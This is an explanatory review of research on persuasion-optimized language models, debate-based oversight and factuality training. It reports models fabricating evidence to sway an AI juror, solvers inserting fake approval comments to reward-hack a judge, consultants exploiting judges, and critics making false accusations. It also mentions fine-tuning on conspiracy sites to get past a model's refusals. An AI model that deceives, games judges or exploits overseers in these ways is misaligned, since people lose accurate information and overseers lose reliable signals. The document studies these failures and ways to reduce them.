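In the largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They instructed the model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

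To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to create a reward model, which predicted how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the conversational model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest prediction. The researchers call this a form of post-training, but it is best-of-N selection and leaves the conversational model's weights unchanged. Their second method was SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment.

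They tested both methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, which they had first trained for ordinary chat. The table gives the effects in percentage points, along with two other comparisons from the same experiments.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies, Llama 3.1 | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations, Llama 3.1 | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
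| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use made-up information, Llama 3.1 405B | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The reward model's effect on accuracy was small, but it came with 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. A model that had been making five claims, 80% of them accurate, would go from 4 true claims and 1 false one to about 4.8 true and 1.4 false. On models that their developers had already trained heavily, such as GPT-4.5, the reward model added only 0.63 points of persuasion on average, possibly because those models' candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice.

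SFT had the opposite pattern, so training on persuasive text doesn't have to make a model less accurate. This may be because many of the most persuasive conversations came from larger models, which also tended to make more accurate claims.

The amount of information a model gives seems to explain much of its persuasiveness. Of eight prompting strategies, the most persuasive told the model to present facts and evidence, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. But models became less accurate as they made more claims. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

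False claims may be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. The model told to make things up was no more persuasive, although this test is weak because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded better. Either way, the reward model predicted only changes of opinion, so training did not penalise false claims that helped to fill out a reply.

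The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training method. Such a system would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%, which means 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

### A prosecutor that invents evidence

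Choosing among a dozen replies puts fairly mild pressure on a model. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) applied more pressure by training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They turned 1,221 trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game in which one model plays the prosecutor and another the juror. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any specific fact absent from the case as a fabrication.

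The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

final probability of guilt − initial probability of guilt

plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A neutral juror starts at 50%. A stubborn one starts at 10% and has instructions to demand overwhelming, corroborated evidence.

After 100 training steps against the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. This juror starts out 10% sure of guilt, so a shift of 0.86 leaves it 96% sure on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Nearly every game against the stubborn juror now contained at least one, compared with 73% of games against the neutral juror.

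In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub. The case file contained neither, and the court records in the dataset end in 1913, before surveillance video existed. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented, but the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. The prosecutor therefore had a strong incentive to invent evidence, since the juror looked for decisive proof and couldn't question it.

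The habit carried over to games the models had not trained on, one in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house and another in which a nutritionist advises a patient. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled in these games.

Honest arguments could also earn a high reward. Wei and colleagues looked for 42 persuasion strategies in 8,800 games and measured how strongly each was associated with the juror's final belief, controlling for the case, the prosecutor model and the prompt. Misrepresenting evidence, telling the juror what to believe and inventing facts had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The reward did not favour either kind of strategy, so the model could settle on whichever was easiest to learn.

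To test whether the model could tell that its claims were false, the researchers then showed it fabricated claims and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. They call a claim deception if the model can tell it is unsupported but presents it anyway, and hallucination if the model takes it to be true. They found both. Fabricated claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but later models were worse at recognising any given set of claims. Models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when they saw only the case file.

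The model's answers to the question during the trial are hard to interpret, even though the question included an instruction to answer truthfully. A model that has learned to win convictions might keep lying when questioned, and the test would record this as hallucination. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model both lies and hallucinates than of how much each contributes.

### Which remedies worked

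Before training, telling the models which strategies were forbidden reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game (distinct kinds of distortion or coercion) by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. SFT on honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini reduced it by 45% and 16%, respectively. But once training rewarded only the shift in belief, the forbidden strategies soon returned. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes listed the forbidden strategies just before using them.

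Changing the reward worked better. An LLM judge checked each game for 11 misaligned strategies and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. In both versions below, the prompt also listed the forbidden strategies.

| Training with the penalty | Fewer misaligned strategies, 4B and 8B | Gain in belief shift, 4B and 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations first | 56.7%, 55.3% | 27.3%, 26.0% |
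| SFT on GPT-5.4-mini's honest arguments first | 72.1%, 60.5% | 31.0%, 48.5% |

Honesty reduced the gain in persuasion, since training without the penalty had raised the belief shift by about 76% and 132%. The demonstrations made a lasting difference only when combined with the penalty. They presumably gave the model some effective honest arguments to build on.

With a penalty of 0.3, a forbidden strategy increases the model's reward only if it raises the juror's final probability of guilt by more than 30 percentage points. But the penalty applies only once per kind of strategy, so a model that has invented one witness can invent a second with no further penalty. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, the category that includes fabrication. An obvious next test would be to penalise every false claim.

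Teaching the model to recognise fabrications did much less. An extra training objective made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it still used about as many misaligned strategies as before, so failing to recognise fabrications can't be the main reason for the behaviour.

The same Qwen model played the juror, supplied the penalties and counted the strategies afterwards, so the prosecutor could have learned to use strategies in ways that model would miss. Human reviewers checked 30 games and agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts, which is fairly reassuring. Human jurors might be harder to fool than a model instructed to believe the evidence, and the largest prosecutor had only 14 billion parameters.

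### Preference pairs that record persuasion

Neither of these experiments used DPO. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used IPO, the variant with a finite target for the margin. Their data recorded people's agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. From two arguments for the same claim, they marked the one with the larger shift in agreement as chosen. The label therefore directly measures persuasion, regardless of the argument's accuracy.

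The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They first used SFT on conspiracy websites, because the model refused requests to write persuasively, then SFT on persuasive arguments, and finally IPO. Afterwards, 835 Americans each read texts on ten political issues, all from one source. The texts were personalised, except for the neutral ones.

| Source of the texts | Average attitude change |
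|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| SFT on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same, then SFT on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then IPO | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

SFT on persuasive arguments made a clear difference of 0.30 standard deviations. IPO added 0.03, which was not significant. With about 175 readers in each group, the standard error of the IPO estimate is roughly 0.11, so the data can't rule out a benefit of 0.2. The IPO pairs also came from the same arguments as the second SFT stage, which may have left little to learn from them.

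GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, which is odd because it had a persuasive prompt and the readers' personal details. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points. Something about the texts or the measurement must have differed between the studies, which makes the null result for IPO harder to trust. Dalmiere and colleagues also didn't check whether the arguments were accurate, so we can't tell from their study how persuasion labels affect a model's honesty.

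### Debate and consultancy

In all these experiments, one model makes its case and no one argues against it. Researchers who study how people could supervise more capable AI systems call this consultancy. The consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and a judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two models argue for different answers and the judge picks one. For example, a consultant could claim that winter comes from the Earth's distance to the Sun, and the judge would hear no rebuttal. In a debate, the opponent could point out that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January.

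One reason to expect different results is that a consultancy judge's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 70%. If training teaches consultants a trick that raises both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, they win more often, but accuracy stays at 70%. If the trick adds 5 points for right answers and 20 for wrong ones, accuracy falls to 62.5%.

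Both sides in a debate can use the same persuasive trick. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, its decision depends only on the difference in strength between the two cases, so a trick that helps both equally has no effect. Training then improves the judge's accuracy if it strengthens the case for right answers more than the case for wrong ones. The hope behind debate is that this will happen because right answers are easier to defend.

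In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges could not. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story's text. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. An LLM judge was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with only the question and answers.

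The researchers then made the models more persuasive through best-of-N selection and revision of their arguments, without changing any weights. This made the LLM judge more accurate in debate, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but less accurate in consultancy, because consultants improved more at defending wrong answers. One explanation Khan and colleagues give for the consultants' result is that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for wrong answers.

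### Training debaters with DPO

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a debater's weights with a modified form of DPO. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on transcripts of earlier debates. It debated copies of itself on QuALITY questions, writing two versions of each speech for one side. A fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo judged how each version affected the outcome. Both speeches in a preference pair argued for the same answer, and the preferred one was whichever left the judge more confident in that answer. The training did not use the answer key, so a speech could be preferred even when it argued for a wrong answer.

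Ordinary DPO would use only the order of the two speeches. Arnesen and colleagues also used the judge's confidence, r, and set the target probability that speech A beats speech B at

σ(γ · (r(A) − r(B)))

with γ at 7 for debate. If speech A leaves the judge 70% confident and speech B 50%, the target is σ(1.4), or 80%. The ideal margin is then 1.4 instead of infinite. The loss also has a small term that raises the probability of the better speech, which works against both speeches losing probability.

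After training, the debater beat its SFT version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Consultants trained in the same way also persuaded the judge more often, up from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. The gain from debate is modest but statistically clear, and it is the most direct evidence that DPO on persuasion labels can improve accuracy, at least for the person or model listening.

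Training also led the debaters to quote 96% more words from the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. When GPT-4o replaced the original judge, the ranking of debaters by win rate barely changed (a correlation of 0.98), but the ranking of consultants changed much more (0.51), apparently because they had learned to exploit the original judge.

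The opponent's rebuttals don't seem to have mattered much. The researchers compared four ways of presenting the arguments, averaging over models at all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement comes from seeing the case for both answers, even when neither side has read the other's speech. Judges were as accurate on single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as on two-turn debates. The opponent may have mattered more during training, when unsupported assertions had to compete with a well-evidenced case for the other answer.

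A later experiment, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), compared persuasion with truth as the goal of a debate. It kept the models' weights fixed and evolved their prompts over 20 generations, discarding the weaker half each time. One version kept prompts that won debates, while the other used prompts in teams of two and kept them if the judge reached the right answer. With persuasion as the goal, the gap between performance on the training questions and on new questions was up to 13.94% smaller, and accuracy on new questions was as good or better.

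Some tests used as few as three training questions, so an objective based on the answer key could easily overfit to them. Rewarding debate wins doesn't involve the answer key, so there is less to memorise. The result concerns generalisation and provides little evidence about honesty. In one run, the prompts based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but those based on deception overtook them in the last two.

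### Critics, bluffing and weak judges

The strongest recent result comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which a Gemini model learned to solve competition-style maths problems by reinforcement learning, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each answer was right, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the vote and received one minus the solver's reward. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

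Without the critic, the solver soon learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments written as though the judge had already approved the solution. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained such comments. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and was much more stable afterwards. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

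The critic was less honest than the results suggest. It ignored an instruction to confirm correct solutions, because only attacks could earn a reward. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues had this problem, although the solver's accuracy rose.

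Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. The critic then mostly made false accusations, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to that of the standard judge without a reply. Rebuttals helped here, unlike in the reading experiments, perhaps because there were more false accusations to rebut.

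In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic improves a judge's labels, but did not train models on those labels. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. The critic could agree with the answer. In three pairings, the critic clearly improved the labels, and the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference.

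In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique to read. With OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the share of correct verdicts that involved some verification fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. The judge was summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a better critic and a judge that checked always occurred together, so their effects can't be separated.

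Judges that can't follow a debate may be more accurate when the models work together to resolve their disagreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weak judges expert-level science questions on which two stronger models disagreed. With standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the models could instead look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds, accuracy rose to 62.1%. But this method assumes that the models are trying to find the truth. A model rewarded for persuading the judge would have no reason to concede, and Jiang and colleagues didn't train any models with that reward.

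### What a false claim costs

These results look contradictory if one asks only whether persuasion was the reward. They make more sense if one asks whether a false claim is a good bet for the speaker. Suppose a false claim earns g if the judge believes it and loses k if the judge sees through it, which happens with probability c. Making the claim pays when

(1 − c) · g > c · k

or when c is below g / (g + k). If being caught costs as much as being believed earns, a false claim pays until the judge catches half of them. If being caught costs three times as much, it stops paying at one in four.

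In the courtroom game, c was close to zero because the juror was told to believe the evidence and nobody spoke for the defendant. In the political conversations, participants could have doubted a claim, but few were likely to look it up during a nine-minute chat. The courtroom penalty worked by lowering the model's reward even when the juror was fooled.

Debate raises c by giving somebody a reason to expose false claims, but only if the judge can tell a true accusation from a false one. Verified quotations made this easier in the reading experiments. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. Verification was not enough by itself, since the consultants had it too. With no opponent, a consultant can mislead with real quotations by leaving out the ones that count against it. The maths critic did act as an opponent,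 but a weak judge often failed to check its accusations.

The comparison between the two groups of studies is indirect. The political and courtroom experiments counted false claims by the speaker, while the debate experiments mostly measured whether the judge or solver got the right answer. A debater can make false claims and still help the judge reach the truth. A more direct test would add a defence lawyer to the courtroom game, which none of these studies did. The trained debaters and critics also faced only LLM judges, so it is unclear how well people would resist them.

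In ordinary DPO, the easiest lesson to apply is in labelling, where a second model can criticise each answer before an LLM judge chooses between them. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a single critique gave almost all the benefit of a full debate, while a second advocate for the same answer did not close the gap on programming problems. A developer would first need to test, on questions with known answers, whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's objections or just repeats them.

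## What happens when factual checks decide the label?

An LLM judge that reads a critic's objections still has to decide which side is right. A developer can instead check each answer's claims against some standard of truth and use the result to set the label, so that the less accurate answer loses however well it reads. Many published experiments report that training on these labels makes models more accurate. However, a recent attempt to reproduce five of them found much smaller gains, and some models have learned to pass the checks in unhelpful ways.

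### From claims to a label

A developer usually starts by prompting a language model to split each answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one fact. A second program searches for evidence about each claim and decides whether it supports the claim. The answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported. The developer scores several answers to the same prompt this way, then marks a high-scoring answer as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected.

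The tilt answer about winter contains four claims: the Earth's axis is tilted, in winter your half of the planet leans away from the Sun, sunlight then arrives at a lower angle, and the days are short. An astronomy textbook supports all four, so the answer scores 100%. The orbit answer contains five claims, and two are true. The orbit is an ellipse, and the distance to the Sun changes by about five million kilometres. The other three are false, because the shape of the orbit doesn't cause the seasons, and the Earth isn't farthest from the Sun in northern winter or closest in northern summer. The orbit answer therefore scores 40%, and the tilt answer becomes the chosen answer.

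Chosen answers in real data usually contain errors, because even the best of ten flawed biographies has some. Ordinary DPO makes the false claims in the chosen answer more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by labelling individual sentences. The model learns only from the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one, so training on the winter pair would not penalise the orbit answer's accurate sentence about the ellipse. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* uses a variant of DPO that corrects pairs in an existing preference dataset when the preferred answer is the less factual one. This variant needs only a yes-or-no factuality label for each answer.

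### What an answer can be checked against

Factual checks most often compare claims with documents. FActScore, a widely used metric, checks claims against Wikipedia, while its successor VeriScore searches the web and ignores statements that can't be verified. Both count a claim without supporting evidence as a failure, whether it is false or true but obscure.

Where an answer key exists, checking against it takes less work and gives a more definite result, but a match with the key doesn't show whether the rest of a long answer is right.

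Entailment models estimate the probability that one text implies another. In summarisation, they can test whether the source implies each sentence of the summary. For a multiple-choice question, they can test whether an explanation implies the correct option. An explanation could pass that test and still contain a false claim. For example, "Winter is cold because the Earth's axis is tilted, which makes the Sun burn less brightly" implies the right cause of winter but is wrong about the Sun.

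Factual checks can use the model's own confidence instead of outside evidence. A developer turns each claim into a question, asks the model many times, and scores the claim by how often the most common answer comes up.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) combines several factual checks to label pairs of summaries, then trains a model on those pairs with DPO. Combining checks can cancel a mistake that only one of them makes, but not a mistake they share.

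### The first DPO experiments

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, showed that DPO could learn from automatic factual labels. They cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, which makes human labels expensive. Instead, they sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people, scored them with FActScore, and paired every two biographies of the same person whose scores differed, which gave up to 45 pairs per person. They did the same with answers to medical questions.

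| Llama-2-7B, biographies | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat, trained with ordinary RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| DPO on FActScore labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| DPO on the model's own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

DPO on FActScore labels cut the error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions compared with Llama-2-Chat. Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to produce the labels and to measure the results, but they also paid people to check answers from the older Llama-1 model. On biographies, human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, while FActScore rose from 67% to 92%. FActScore overestimated accuracy in both cases, but the human ratings confirmed the gain. The trained models also wrote in a less conversational style.

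Biographies are an easy case, because accuracy is nearly all that matters and Wikipedia covers the subject. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gain holds in a general assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on human-written answers and then ran standard DPO, with the model itself judging how well each answer followed the instructions. The FActScore on biographies fell from 44.7 to 42.3. DPO had taught the model to write more, but much of the extra text was wrong. True claims per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6, and false ones from 26.8 to 35.0.

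Training on factual pairs alone raised the score to 47.1, but the model won only 40.8% of comparisons with the standard DPO model on general instructions. FLAME combines both kinds of pair and uses factual ones only for prompts that call for facts. It also replaces the human-written SFT answers to those prompts with the model's own. The final model scored 47.9 on biographies and won 51.2% of comparisons, so it was more accurate and apparently no less helpful.

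A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that correct factual labels can still do harm. Lin and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool, which raised its score from 39.1 to 55.4. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer its answers with the tool over its answers without it. After this training, its score without the tool fell from 39.1 to 23.5, and it made 35 false claims per biography, up from 22. The chosen answers were full of facts that the model had not learned, and it seems to have learned to write as if it had search results. When the researchers used FActScore to rank answers the model wrote without the tool, and trained on those rankings, the score rose to 41.6.

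Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers produces better models. For factual training, it also matters whether the model could already have learned the facts in the chosen answer.

### Factual rewards in online reinforcement learning

Since 2025, much of the work has moved from fixed pairs to reinforcement learning, with a program checking the model's new answers during training. This needs a fast checker. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time VeriScore takes per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, then trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO. If an answer makes T claims and F of them have support, its reward is

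F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a judge finds it better than the base model's answer, otherwise 0]

The first term is approximately factual precision. The second rewards detail, and the third is meant to reward relevance and general quality. λ and μ are weights. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The researchers tried several combinations of these terms and also trained a DPO model on pairs ranked by precision. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. All the trained models went through SFT first. GPT-4o judged the comparisons with the base model.

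| Training signal | Precision | True claims per answer | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| DPO, precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The GRPO model rewarded for precision and detail scored very well on the factual measures but did worst in the comparisons. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model from an early run described him as an immigration attorney, apologised for having few details, and then listed facts about immigration law.

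Chen, Kulikov and colleagues present the last row as a success for online training over DPO, but their DPO pairs did not account for relevance. Without a relevance term, GRPO's win rate was 43.5%, so adding the term accounts for about 11 of the 17 points between DPO and the best model. Nobody tested DPO on pairs ranked by both precision and relevance, which would be the fairer comparison.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the score with a binary reward for the whole answer. A larger model checks the answer against passages from the web, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Adding true claims therefore can't offset a false one. They tested this reward and several alternatives on Qwen3-8B.

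| Training | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, LLM judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing verdict | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Rewarding a judge's overall impression made the answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 out of 10. The all-or-nothing reward cut the number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the model mostly dropped incorrect claims, and the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

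Training also taught the model to answer "I don't know", which it did 55% of the time on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The published rates imply that for every 100 questions it gave about two fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones, which seems a good tradeoff for most purposes.

The all-or-nothing reward isn't well suited to DPO because, for many prompts, the sampled answers all pass or all fail, which leaves no pair to train on.

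Other designs restore some of the older rewards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks answers against a list of facts prepared before training, but it also adds a length penalty and deliberately rewards fluency by using a preference reward model to score readability. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the VeriScore reward and the all-or-nothing reward as its two baselines, and likewise adds detail and relevance terms to VeriScore to prevent very short answers.

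### Mixing entailment with a quality score

Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, return to DPO and build their labels from an entailment model. The task is to explain the correct answer to a multiple-choice question in biology, medicine or law. The questions and SFT explanations come from PeerWise, a site where students write practice questions for each other. The entailment model gives each explanation a score N between 0 and 1 for how strongly it implies the correct option. A second language model, the verifier, rates the explanation's quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale this rating to a number V between 0 and 1.

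They combine the two scores in one of two ways:

additive score = 0.5 · N + 0.5 · V

multiplicative score = 0.7N · 0.3V − a small length penalty, or 0 if the explanation covers too little of the correct option's wording

Two explanations form a preference pair if their scores differ by at least 0.05. The scores mix an entailment signal with a verifier signal because entailment alone can reward an explanation for just repeating the answer, and the verifier alone can reward wordiness.

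The additive formula can favour an explanation that is worse on one of the two scores, although Bao and colleagues write that every chosen explanation beats the rejected one on both. For example, an explanation with N = 0.9 and V = 0.5 scores 0.70 and beats one with N = 0.1 and V = 1, which scores 0.55. In the multiplicative formula, the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 multiply to 0.21, so they don't give entailment more influence than quality. In the resulting pairs, the chosen explanations had entailment scores 17 to 18 times as high as the rejected ones but practically the same verifier scores, so entailment was deciding nearly all the labels.

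Entailment improved over SFT in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject, though the improvements varied a lot between models.

| Model | Average entailment after SFT | After DPO | Subjects improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.14 | 0.36 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.26 | 0.36 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2 of 5 |

The entailment model that labelled the training pairs also produced these scores. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the evaluation with a different one. Until somebody does, the gains could partly reflect explanations written to suit that model.

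Even LLaMA-2's large gains may have little to do with mixing the labels. On biology questions from Cardiff University, its score rose from 0.056 after SFT to 0.321 after DPO on the mixed labels. Two earlier versions used only the verifier's ratings as labels and reached 0.297 and 0.291, so about nine tenths of the gain came without any entailment signal. All three DPO models took around 6 seconds per answer, compared with 20 for the SFT model, so they probably wrote much shorter explanations, which may be easier for the entailment model to connect to the answer.

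The results for Qwen3-8B on the same questions are worse. The SFT model scored 0.196. DPO on entailment alone lowered this to 0.142, DPO on the verifier alone to 0.137, and the multiplicative mixture to 0.182. According to the text, both mixtures beat the single signals, but the detailed results put the additive one at 0.141 or 0.139, slightly below entailment alone. The test has only 100 questions, so each average could have a standard error of up to 0.04 and the differences may be noise, but it is still a poor sign that training on this score did not raise it.

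The researchers also argue that LLM judges can't be trusted on such tasks, because GPT-4o-mini preferred a wordy SFT model to a more logical DPO model 69% of the time. That DPO model was one of the verifier-only versions, so the result doesn't concern the mixed labels. Entailment scores were also the only evidence that the shorter explanations were better. The same judge preferred the mixed-label Qwen3 model to its SFT version 95% of the time, and preferred GPT-4o-mini's own answers to the mixed-label model's 95% of the time. The researchers count the first result as evidence for their method and attribute the second to the judge's bias towards length. The judge may well have that bias, but if so, the first result is weak evidence for the method.

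PeerWise answer keys also contain errors. In a later check, the researchers dropped every question whose official answer differed from the one most students chose. This removed 86 of 1,041 questions from Cardiff and 75 of 459 from Sydney. Some of those questions may have been hard but correctly keyed. Where the key is wrong, though, a model trained to support it learns to argue for a wrong answer.

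### Five methods on one benchmark

Each of these papers used its own models, data and metrics, so their gains aren't comparable. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published the first independent reproduction of five methods:

- FLAME, which uses DPO.
- FactAlign, which uses KTO with factual labels for whole answers and for single sentences.
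- KnowRL, which uses GRPO and an answer key, with some credit for declining to answer.
- FactGRPO, their name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.
- FAITH, which uses PPO with a reward that depends on whether the model seems to know the answer.

The researchers first repeated each experiment in its original setting, as far as the released code and data allowed. They could not fully reproduce any method's results. FLAME was still more accurate than standard DPO, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. The original finding that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not hold up, because the model won only 37.7% of comparisons instead of 51.2%. The researchers had to use their own reward models and a newer judge, which may explain part of the difference. FactAlign's released model was better than its starting point, but a model retrained without the general-purpose data used in the original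 was worse.

KnowRL's released model reproduced its published gain on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but it declined 93% of all questions, up from 10%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two out of 500.

Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them the same way. The biography columns use VeriScore, and the last one counts only claims that are also relevant to the question.

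| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Supported | Supported and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factual training | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method clearly beat the untrained model. FAITH's precision is high because its answers are about three words long. FactGRPO gained a small but significant 0.017 on a measure that combines relevant precision with the number of relevant facts, but this gain disappeared when the researchers changed the number of facts they expected in a full answer. Online and offline methods did about equally well.

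These results cast serious doubt on the methods but don't prove that they fail. The researchers trained only LoRA adapters, which are small added sets of weights, and ran each method once. They trained FactGRPO for about a tenth of the published number of steps. For FLAME's SFT stage, they reused answers written by Llama-2-70B, although the method depends on a model learning from its own answers. The factual training itself also changed very little. Accuracy on TruthfulQA had already fallen to 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH after SFT, so the DPO or reinforcement learning stage didn't cause those losses. The published gains are probably fragile and dependent on details that are hard to copy.

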